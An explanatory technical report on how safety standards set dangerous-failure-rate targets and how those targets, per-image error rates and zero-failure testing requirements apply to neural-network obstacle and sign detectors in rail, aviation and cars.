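# Failure-rate targets for AI components: the limits of testing and the role of analytical safety arguments

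## What failure rates do safety standards require, and how do they treat software?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as a controller that brakes a train or a system that shuts down a reactor. Its central standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes for electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Railways and carmakers have their own standards, which follow its general scheme, and civil aviation has a separate but comparable set. All these standards limit how often equipment may fail dangerously, and the strictest limits are between one failure in a hundred million hours and one in a billion.

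Engineers now want to give some of these tasks to AI components, which are parts of a system, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data. Someone then has to show that the component meets the failure-rate limit. Conventional software posed the same problem decades ago, and engineers still dispute the answer that the standards adopted.

Obstacle detection on railways is a good example. Driverless metros have run for decades on closed lines, where platform doors and secured tracks keep obstacles away. An open main line has no such protection, so a driverless train there needs a system to watch the track in place of the driver. *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues, 2022) attributes over 83% of significant accidents on European railways to obstacles on the line, including people on the track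 and vehicles at level crossings, and puts the deaths at almost 1,000 a year. The example is still partly hypothetical, because railways so far use AI only where safety does not depend on it, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom.

Stopping the train before an obstacle is a *safety function*, an action that a system must perform to keep a given hazard acceptably unlikely. The detector performs the first part of this function. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) defines the detector's main hazard as signalling "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present. A false alarm is mostly a nuisance, though *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) also counts needless emergency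 braking as a safety matter.

### From tolerable accidents to a target for one function

How often the detector may miss an obstacle depends first on how much harm regulators judge tolerable. In the United Kingdom, for instance, the highest tolerable risk of death for a worker in a large industrial plant is 1 in 1,000 per year, with a target of 1 in a million, according to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024). European railway law also sets maximum rates for technical failures. A failure that could directly kill many people may occur at most once in 10⁹ hours. For a failure that threatens only a very small number of people, but could kill at least one, the limit is once in 10⁷ hours.

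Foreste and Viacava (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, show how these two figures become targets for single functions. Their analysis, part of a European rail research programme, covers the modules that take over the driver's actions on an automated train, but not obstacle detection, which a sister project handles. For each function, they asked what accident a failure could cause and took the legal figure as the initial limit. They then looked for barriers, meaning anything independent of the function that could prevent its failure from causing an accident. A barrier can be another technical system, a member of staff or a physical condition. For example, if the holding brake fails to engage at a station, the train rolls away only if the track slopes.

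Each barrier permits a looser limit on the function's failure rate. Suppose the initial limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour and an independent barrier catches 99 out of 100 failures. The function may then fail at 10⁻⁷ per hour without raising the accident rate. In Foreste and Viacava's results, the command that starts opening the doors kept the full 10⁻⁹ limit, while the limit for monitoring the fire alarm was relaxed to 10⁻⁵. The relaxed limits depend on the barriers, which the analysis assumes are fully independent of the function. Many of the barriers it lists were proposals that did not yet exist.

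### The limits in figures

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and uses two measures of failure. *PFD* is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand, for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown. *PFH* is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, for functions that act continuously or often. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's ranges, which are shown below. The last column converts the hourly rates into years of continuous running.

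| Level | PFD (per demand) | PFH (per hour) | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

A function's failure rate must be below the upper end of the range for its SIL. On the Copenhagen metro, speed profile control is a SIL 4 function and vehicle door management is SIL 3, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues.

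*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) lists three inputs to the failure target for a function that acts on demand: the tolerable level of risk, the frequency of the initiating event, and the consequence if nothing stops that event. For example, suppose a plant can tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years, and pressure rises dangerously once in ten years. The target is the first frequency divided by the second, so the relief system may fail on at most one demand in 1,000.

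No official target exists yet for obstacle detection on main lines, and the proposals differ considerably. For a slow freight train, Gleirscher and colleagues use a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the rate a SIL 3 function must stay below, because a collision would endanger fewer people than one with a passenger train. They find support in ATO-RISK, a project for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research. Braband's *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation* describes the project's semi-quantitative method. Thomas and Conrad report proposals ranging from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3, and a figure of 1% failure on demand from the German project safe.trAIn.

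These two ways of stating the target differ more than they appear to. IEC 61508 uses PFH when demands come more than once a year, so the choice of measure depends on how often a train meets an obstacle. That can be roughly estimated from a survey by Rosić and colleagues, in which 68 Serbian train drivers, with an average of 21.7 years' experience, recalled 743 collisions and near misses with people, vehicles, animals, objects and other trains. If each drove for 1,500 hours a year, that is one event in about 3,000 hours. A busy train runs for longer than that in a year, so PFH would apply to its detector. A detector that missed 1% of such obstacles would miss one every 300,000 hours, about thirty times as often as Gleirscher and colleagues allow. The drivers' memories are inexact and many misses would do no harm, but these factors are unlikely to account for a thirtyfold difference.

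European law also permits a comparison with an existing system, and Rosić and colleagues conclude that a detector must be at least as safe as the driver it replaces. But nobody has a firm figure for how safe drivers are. Some analysts assume a human error rate of 10⁻³ per hour. Thomas and Conrad doubt this figure, citing a finding that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. One reason they cannot avoid more is that a train at 160 km/h needs roughly a kilometre to stop, while drivers notice a person in a safety jacket at about 400 metres, according to *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025).

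In aviation, a *catastrophic failure condition*, such as the loss of all flight controls, must occur less than once in 10⁹ flight hours. The regulators' guidance derives this limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them were caused by aircraft systems, which gives a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The guidance assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would still have a chance of about 0.1 of experiencing the failure at least once.

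The standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. This grading does not use a tolerable accident rate. The standard sets failure-rate targets only for random hardware failures: below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for ASIL D, and below 10⁻⁷ for ASIL C and, as a recommendation, ASIL B.

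### Random and systematic failures

That restriction reflects a distinction that all these standards make. A *random hardware failure* comes from physical degradation or disturbance, such as a contact wearing out or a capacitor drying up. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but manufacturers can measure a failure rate by observing thousands of identical parts. When a system needs all its parts to work, their failure rates add up. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reproduces a Siemens example of an emergency stop in which the safety processor contributes 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, the input module 1 × 10⁻⁹ and the output module 2 × 10⁻⁹. The sum, 5 × 10⁻⁹, is a twentieth of what SIL 3 allows, which leaves the rest for the button and the contactors.

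A *systematic failure* follows deterministically from a fault in specification, design, data or manufacture, and recurs whenever the same conditions occur. Software fails only in this way because it does not wear out. Every copy contains the same faults, so testing a thousand copies under the same conditions reveals no more than testing one. A neural network's mistakes are harder to classify.

The standards address systematic faults by prescribing ways of working. Each element has a *systematic capability*, from SC 1 to SC 4, which grades the confidence that its developers have adequately avoided or controlled such faults. A SIL 3 function needs SC 3 elements, a PFH or PFD in the SIL 3 range, and a minimum level of hardware redundancy. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* describes the software part of IEC 61508 as containing over 200 requirements that contribute to sixteen desirable properties,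 including correctness, predictability and freedom from ambiguity. The techniques become more demanding as the SIL rises. From SIL 2 upwards, the standard highly recommends that tests execute every statement of the program. From SIL 3 they should also take every branch, and at SIL 4 they should show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA, applies the same logic to aviation software under different labels. The software's *development assurance level* depends on the severity of the worst failure it could contribute to, and ranges from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. Level A has 71 objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and documentation, level D has 26, and level E has none.

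### Why a SIL 3 process does not demonstrate the SIL 3 number

Neither standard requires developers to measure a failure rate for their software. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The reason it gives, quoted by Daniels and Tudor, is that the available prediction methods did not give results one could be confident in.

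According to Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), IEC 61508 implies a limit on how often software may fail but does not require developers to show that their software meets it. The standard assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) to a safety function, the SIL comes with a failure rate, and the software that carries out the function inherits the SIL. If the function may fail only once in 10⁷ hours, its software may not fail more often than that. The standard recommends development methods, including probabilistic testing, which is highly recommended at SIL 4, but a developer can satisfy the standard without doing such testing. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had shown an assessor the software's actual reliability.

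The link between the methods and the number therefore rests on professional judgement. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) bases that judgement on experience from past projects, which the standards have consolidated, and accepts that engineers cannot assign a level to a car's software directly from a calculated rate. Two teams may follow the same SIL 3 process, and one program may have no faults while the other has a fault that appears every month, but the difference would not appear in the paperwork. Testing could reveal it, but supporting a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes tens of millions of failure-free hours.

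In practice, analysts may treat the missing failure rate as zero. Gleirscher and colleagues draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard, for their obstacle detector. They assume that no systematic faults remain in the voters, sensors, communication links and other components, because developers will write the software to SIL 4. They assign a separate probability only to the image recognition missing an obstacle.

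### Should software have a failure rate at all?

Littlewood and Strigini argue that it is unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify risk everywhere else. They note that the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ is usually quoted with the words "excluding software faults", though passengers have no reason to care which kind of fault causes a crash.

Ladkin and Littlewood accept that software is deterministic but argue that it can still have a failure rate. A program that fails on a certain input will always fail on it, but nobody knows when that input will occur. Suppose a train's detector misses every pedestrian who stands in front of a white van. Such pedestrians appear with some frequency on a given line, and that frequency is the failure rate. It depends on both the program and its surroundings, so it changes when the train moves to another line.

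Daniels and Tudor think this picture misleads engineers in most real cases, because it assumes that the chance of success is the same on every execution. One of their examples is a program whose counter overflows after 65,535 runs. It works every time until then and is certain to fail on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They accept that the statistics may hold for simple software without memory, such as some interlocks.

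The two camps disagree less here than their tone suggests. Ladkin and Littlewood also insist on strict conditions, including that future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, and they treat everything between switching a system on and switching it off as a single trial. Defining a trial this way addresses the counter problem if the test includes enough long runs, but not the leap-year problem, because runs in 2017 never include a 29 February.

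Daniels and Tudor can support their case for rigorous process with an impressive record. In nearly 30 years of DO-178B and its successor, with some 27,000 commercial jets in service by 2021, no aircraft has been lost in passenger service because software developed under these standards failed to implement its requirements. But this record is itself a count of outcomes. It is some evidence about the average product of a mature industry, but little evidence about a new program in a new role. It also leaves out accidents caused by faulty requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the software did what its requirements specified and pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. An obstacle detector is more vulnerable to faulty requirements than a flight computer, because nobody can fully specify what counts as an obstacle.

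Both sides agree that testing cannot confirm a rate such as 10⁻⁹ before a system enters service. Littlewood and Strigini infer that society should be wary of depending so heavily on complex software. Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers should stop asking for the number and work on better requirements and mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini seem to be right on the narrow point, because entering zero for software in a calculation that adds up hardware failures is a numerical claim about the software, and it is stronger than the evidence from the development process can support.

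### The assurance case

An assessor who must approve the detector anyway needs a way to weigh hardware failure rates, development records and test results together. This is usually an *assurance case*, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a top claim, for example that the detector wrongly reports a clear track less than once in 10⁷ hours on certain lines at up to 120 km/h. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until each rests on something an assessor can inspect, such as a failure-rate calculation or a test report. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), which describes the safety case that safe.trAIn built for an AI obstacle detector, names the two common notations, Goal Structuring Notation and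 Claim-Argument-Evidence. For conventional software, much of the argument can consist of showing that the developers followed the standard. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), by a working group of the IET, the British engineering institution, concludes that AI components need other safety arguments because the methods that produce them differ so much from those the standards recommend.

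## Are a neural network's errors random or systematic failures?

Safety standards set numerical targets for random hardware failures but only prescribe working methods to guard against systematic ones. A neural network's errors seem to fit both categories. They result from its design and training, as software bugs result from code, but they also occur at a rate that engineers can estimate, as they do for relay failures. The errors enter the failure-rate calculation only if the assessor classifies them as random.

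A neural network that its developers freeze before use no longer learns, so it is a fixed mathematical function. If it classifies an image of a person on the track as "clear", it will classify the identical image the same way tomorrow, and so will every copy on other trains. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), a survey, therefore counts biased training data and fragile models as systematic errors, like ordinary software bugs. It adds that IEC 61508 does not explicitly specify how its categories apply to machine learning.

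The randomness comes from the inputs, because nobody knows when the network will receive an image on which it fails. Ladkin and Littlewood make the same argument about conventional software.

### The failure-probability formula

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a learned model by a formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

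P(failure) = Σ w(x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the network handles x wrongly and 0 otherwise. The sum over all possible inputs is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong.

Suppose a detector fails in only two kinds of scene: a person in grey clothing in fog, which makes up 2 in 100,000 scenes on a certain line, and a person with the low sun behind them, which makes up 5 in 100,000. The failure probability is then 7 in 100,000. On a line with five times as much fog, the same detector would have a failure probability of 15 in 100,000. Engineers call the probabilities with which different inputs occur in real use the *operational profile*.

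Nobody can compute this sum for a camera, because there are too many possible images to list. Testers instead draw a sample of inputs that follows the operational profile and count the wrong answers. This estimates a long-run average error rate. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that a system that receives only a finite number of inputs may experience a different rate, even if its developers know the true one exactly.

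### Charging the errors to the hardware budget

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating a neural network's errors like random failures. Braband works for the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They read IEC 61508 as requiring predictable systems, and argue that an AI component is predictable only statistically. They conclude that its errors should count toward the permitted rate of dangerous random failures.

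Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. They split the 10% failure probability that SIL 1 allows equally between the hardware and the algorithm, then split the algorithm's 5% in half. One half covers wrong classifications. The other covers the developers' uncertainty about those errors, which is the chance that the classifier's parameters, estimated from a limited training sample, lie outside their estimated ranges. At SIL 4, the same division would allow the algorithm 5 failures in 100,000 demands.

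Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, similarly propose including an upper bound on the network's error probability in the hazard rate of the whole system. They note that this goes beyond what ISO 26262 requires for ordinary software. The bounds come from learning theory and limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. At the time, such bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the errors measured in experiments.

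Counting a network's errors against the failure-rate budget solves a problem that the standards left open for conventional software, where analysts tend to enter a rate of zero for systematic faults. But the network still does not behave like a relay. Two relays of the same type rarely fail in the same hour, whereas two copies of a network fail on the same image, so the usual arithmetic for redundant hardware does not apply. A network's failure rate may also double in fog, while a relay's changes little from one line to the next. Braband and Schäbe's example assumes that the measured number follows a known distribution. They pose the case of points in a plane with an unknown distribution as an open challenge.

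Another argument for the random label comes from *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from French aerospace, rail and car companies. It argues that all machine learning is stochastic, so its products have random as well as systematic errors and existing software standards do not fit them. The training process is stochastic, and small changes in the training data produce a different network with different mistakes. But an assessor approves one particular network, and its mistakes are fixed once its developers have frozen it.

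### Khlaaf's objection to integrity levels for AI

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects borrowing these methods from hardware altogether. Techniques such as fault trees were developed for random hardware failures. In Khlaaf's view, measuring software's systematic failures in the same way is technically infeasible and does nothing to uncover the design mistakes behind them.

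Khlaaf argues that SILs and their associated development methods do not carry over to learned models either. The methods work because engineers determine what a conventional program does when they design and write it. Their design of a learned model determines only how it learns from data, which determine what it learns. A team could write its training software to the strictest rules of IEC 61508 and still produce a network that overlooks people in grey clothing. Khlaaf still wants developers to follow the rules, because faults in the surrounding software also cause harm. In one case, an invalid number in a calculation led to uncontrolled acceleration.

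The claim about infeasibility is too strong for a component like the obstacle detector. Khlaaf writes mainly about general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which people use for so many tasks that no one could say which inputs the formula should cover. As a remedy, Khlaaf proposes defining an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a detector with a narrow domain, this makes the formula's meaning much more definite.

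The argument about process is harder to answer, and it has a consequence that Khlaaf does not draw. If rigorous development gives less confidence in a network than in a conventional program, an assessor has a greater need for a measured failure rate.

### Functional insufficiencies

Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality), for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. In this standard, a *functional insufficiency* is a limit of specification or performance that can cause a hazard. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) apply the standard's causal chain to neural networks.

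In one example, developers train a network without pictures of a new type of stop sign. The network's inability to recognise the sign is the functional insufficiency. It does no harm until the car meets such a sign, which is the triggering condition. The network then fails to report a stop sign, which the standard calls an output insufficiency, and the car may drive on, which is the hazardous behaviour. If the network instead misclassifies the new sign as another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops and the hazardous behaviour doesn't occur.

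This scheme fits a network better than either of the older categories because it covers both the lasting weakness and the event that exposes it. It also helps engineers focus on the cause, which matters because, as Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch point out, different triggering conditions can produce the same wrong output but need different remedies. For example, training on more pictures of the new sign would not protect the network against a sticker designed to fool it.

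Developers still need a number under this scheme, though. ISO 21448 requires them to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring it in the field. That risk depends on how often triggering conditions occur, and the failure-probability formula adds up those frequencies.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines the two views. It accepts that networks fail systematically and that developers should avoid, remove and tolerate faults as far as they can. Since many faults will remain, it also proposes estimating the probability that using the network activates one, and comparing that probability with a target. It adds a separate argument that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so that a lenient target doesn't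 excuse avoidable faults.

A neural network's errors seem best described as both systematic and random, since "systematic" describes why the network errs and "random" describes when. Developers therefore need to try to remove the causes and also include the errors in the failure-rate calculation. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the network's error rate with the acceptable risk. If the error rate is far above that risk, something independent must catch the errors. If the two are similar, the assessor has to count the network's errors together with ordinary development faults. If the error rate is far below, only the ordinary faults matter and the existing standards suffice.

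### From a flight-hour target to a single image

To make that comparison, engineers must translate a target for the whole system into a requirement on the network. Pai, a KBR contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, does this for an aircraft emergency braking system. As the aircraft taxis, a network searches each image from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs. A simple rule then combines the results from successive images to determine whether the system warns the crew.

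Pilots still watch for the signs themselves, so the safety assessment classes a failed warning as minor. Aviation guidance allows minor failures at a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour, a million times the rate for catastrophic ones. Pai takes a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs that the learned component misses from an earlier analysis of the same system. This is a tenth of what the hourly objective allows over an average four-hour flight. Since an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, Pai halves the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this as a limit per flight, but the halving makes it a limit per sign.

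The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system must respond to a sign from 85 metres away. The pilot needs three seconds to react and braking takes about another 20 metres, which leaves a little over one second, enough for the network to process 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.

Pai then assumes that the network misses the sign on each image with the same probability q, independently of the other images. The number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of missing the sign is:

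P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images fail. If q is 10%, the system misses about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the budget. The system uses the whole budget when q reaches 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to keep a margin, so the network must find the sign in at least 90% of test images. Pai calculates that testers need 26,393 independent images to estimate the true rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most one chance in 1,000 of a larger error.

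This requirement depends strongly on the decision rule. By the same formula, a rule requiring only 5 detections would allow misses on about 17% of images, and one requiring 7 would allow about 8%. A looser rule also raises the chance of confirming a sign that is not there, a kind of error that Pai leaves for later work.

### When images fail together

Most of the calculated improvement in the failure rate, from 10% to 0.005%, comes from assuming that errors in the 12 images are independent. This assumption makes a safety target appear easy to meet, because a network that finds 90% of signs in single images is not hard to build. But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light, and the aircraft moves only about a metre and a half between images. If dirt or glare hides the sign in the first image, it probably hides it in the other eleven.

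In the extreme case, the network succeeds or fails on all 12 images together. The system then misses a sign as often as the network misses it on one image, so the per-image miss rate must be below 0.02%. That is 500 times stricter than the 10% that Pai derives. Weaker correlation can also push the system over its budget of 20 missed signs per 100,000. The table below compares four imaginary networks, each of which misses the sign on 10% of images overall.

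| How the misses are distributed | Missed signs per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently across all images | 5 |
| 1 sign in 1,000 missed on every image, the rest independently | 105 |
| 1 sign in 100 missed on every image, the rest independently | about 1,000 |
| All 12 images of a sign fail together | 10,000 |

All four networks meet the per-image requirement, but only the first meets the safety target. A test that counted wrong images would not distinguish them.

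Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but defends the method on two grounds. The first is that random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so a network verified against the requirements will also meet the safety objective. The table contradicts this if developers verify only the single-image requirement. The second is that the binomial model only sets requirements, and developers must verify them, including the limit on missed signs, with realistic image sequences. This is sound, but the deciding test must then count whole approaches to a sign and demonstrate a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ rather than 10%. A similar dependence between test cases weakens many other AI test results.

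*The missing link* (2021) describes the same gap for automated cars, where the hazard usually comes from a sequence of errors but the component works on one image at a time. In its example, a network repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position, and the car calculates the wrong speed for the vehicle from these positions and turns left into its path. The paper's safety argument includes a "linking expression", which bounds the probability of the dangerous sequence in terms of errors on single images. The expression can vary with driving conditions, which affect how the errors are related.

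Recorded data suggest that long runs of misses are common. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran three detection systems on two public collections of recorded drives. One system failed to match a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, or about 160 consecutive images. It found 56% of cars in that collection. If it had missed the other 44% independently from image to image, the probability of 160 successive misses would have been around 10⁻⁵⁷, so the misses were not independent. The failure may be less serious than it sounds, because the evaluation counts a vehicle as missed when the system places it more than two metres from its true position.

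How long a perception error lasts also affects the outcome. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle with varying perception errors. Detecting the other vehicle more of the time reduced collisions only until the share of time reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection made much more difference.

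### Converting between images, demands and hours

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes applying a rule from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety sensors, to learned components. If demands, such as obstacles on the track, arrive D times per hour and a safety function may fail L times per hour, it may fail on at most L/D of its demands. For SIL 3, the specification allows 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per demand, which implies four demands an hour, since the SIL 3 limit is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

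A main-line train meets obstacles far less often. If it meets one in about 3,000 hours, as the Serbian drivers' recollections suggest, the detector can miss 3 obstacles in 10,000 and still meet a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The error rate this allows on a single image depends on how errors combine. The next table applies the same hourly target under different assumptions. It uses Pai's rule of 6 detections in 12 and supposes that the camera takes ten images a second.

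| Unit | Assumption | Highest tolerable failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | One obstacle in 3,000 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Image of an obstacle | Misses independent, 6 detections in 12 needed | 0.13 |
| Image of an obstacle | All images of an obstacle fail together | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Any image | Every wrong answer is dangerous | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

The per-image limits span more than ten orders of magnitude. A developer who quotes a per-image error rate as evidence for an hourly target therefore has to state how many images the system handles, how many contain an obstacle, and how the errors depend on one another.

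Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, make such a conversion for cars on German motorways. They multiply the hourly rate of severe perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a collision. They estimate this probability at about 20% for missed vehicles, using drone recordings of traffic. Human drivers have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. To have no more than one severe accident in 100,000 hours, a car may have at most one severe miss in 20,000 hours (5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour).

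Oboril and colleagues then tested a research detector that finds about 90% of objects. In 1.4 hours of recordings, it made three severe misses, spanning 17 images in total. Counting each image as an error gives 12 errors per hour (the paper prints "errors/second", but its figures yield an hourly rate), while counting each miss once gives 2. They used the higher rate but acknowledge that it is a crude measure, because one miss lasting 500 images would count the same as a hundred misses lasting 5 images each. Either rate is more than 40,000 times the target. The gap is partly due to deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that every missed vehicle is stationary, and a commercial car would combine several sensors.

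### Why benchmark accuracy is not a dangerous failure rate

Developers usually report how a network performs on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled test images. A detector that is right on 99.9% of them and processes ten images a second would make 36,000 decisions an hour, 36 of them wrong if its accuracy is the same in use. A SIL 3 function may fail dangerously at most once in ten million hours. Most of the detector's wrong answers are harmless and many belong to the same event, so the two rates are not directly comparable. An assessor cannot tell from the benchmark accuracy how many of the 36 are dangerous.

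Standard accuracy measures treat all errors alike. As Kaul and colleagues observe, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They graded each error by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve because of it, and between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. The number of errors above the thresholds still overstates the danger, because the method ignores lanes. In one dataset, about 90% of the missed vehicles that counted as critical for braking were outside the car's path.

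The grading can also change which detector looks safer. In the same collection, a system that combined laser and camera data produced 454 critical false alarms for cars, against 4,816 for an older system that used laser data alone. A developer who looked only at false alarms would have chosen the combined system, even though it had more critical misses, 919 against 696. The comparison is not entirely fair, because using a single confidence threshold meant that one system reported cars more readily than the other.

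During training, a network learns by minimising a *loss function*, a formula that scores its mistakes. Abrecht and colleagues note that the usual loss function also doesn't account for danger, so it penalises mistaking a person for road no more than mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers can give dangerous mistakes more weight. Braband and Schäbe think assessors must do the same when they count errors, but warn that the right weights are difficult to find for complex data.

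Kläs and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by defining the dangerous failure before they test. Their example is a network that tells a car whether an image shows a stop sign. The only error that counts is reporting no sign when there is one, without warning that the answer is uncertain. They set the target at 2 such failures in 1,000 images with a stop sign, so the test set needs no other images. They also allow for use outside the intended conditions, for example when a car meant for German roads crosses into France, and assume that the network fails on every image from such use. If these make up 5 images in 10,000, the target for the images from German roads becomes about 1.5 failures in 1,000.

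## How much failure-free testing would each target need?

Once developers have defined a dangerous failure and set a limit on its probability, they can calculate how much testing would support that limit. The shortest sufficient test is one with no failures, and a short formula gives its length. The test takes 2,000 images for a stop-sign network that is allowed to miss about 1.5 signs in 1,000, and more than 3,000 years on one unit for a SIL 3 function that works continuously.

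### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a component fails on any given demand with probability p, whatever happened on earlier demands. It succeeds on one demand with probability 1 − p, and on n demands in a row with probability:

P(no failures in n demands) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 100, the component has a 37% chance of handling 100 demands without failure, so a clean run of 100 proves little. Its chance of handling 300 is only 5%. A tester who has seen 300 successes and no failures can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 1 in 100. For any other limit, the tester sets the expression equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

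n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Equipment that works continuously needs the same calculation in hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, treat such equipment as a program that handles K inputs per hour. It gets through t hours without failure with probability (1 − p)ᴷᵗ, which is very nearly e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ when p is small. The product Kp is the failure rate per hour, r, so:

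P(no failures in t hours) = e⁻ʳᵗ

Setting this to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/r. To support a limit of one failure in ten million hours, a test has to run for about thirty million hours without a failure.

Strictly, "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). Ladkin and Littlewood describe it roughly as a 95% chance that the component meets its limit, but that chance also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

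### From SIL 1 to SIL 4

The next table applies the bound at 95% confidence to the upper limit of each safety integrity level. Ladkin and Littlewood list the same numbers of demands and hours.

| Level | Failure-free demands, for the PFD limit | Failure-free hours, for the PFH limit | Years on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
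| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

Choosing 99% confidence makes every test about half as long again. The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 340,000 years at 95%.

Tests of 3,000 demands and of 30 million hours both support SIL 3, and they represent similar amounts of service. PFD applies to functions that act no more than about once a year, so 3,000 demands represent at least 3,000 years of service, or about 26 million hours. The demand test is quicker because testers can trigger an emergency shutdown many times a day, whereas they cannot speed up a function that works continuously.

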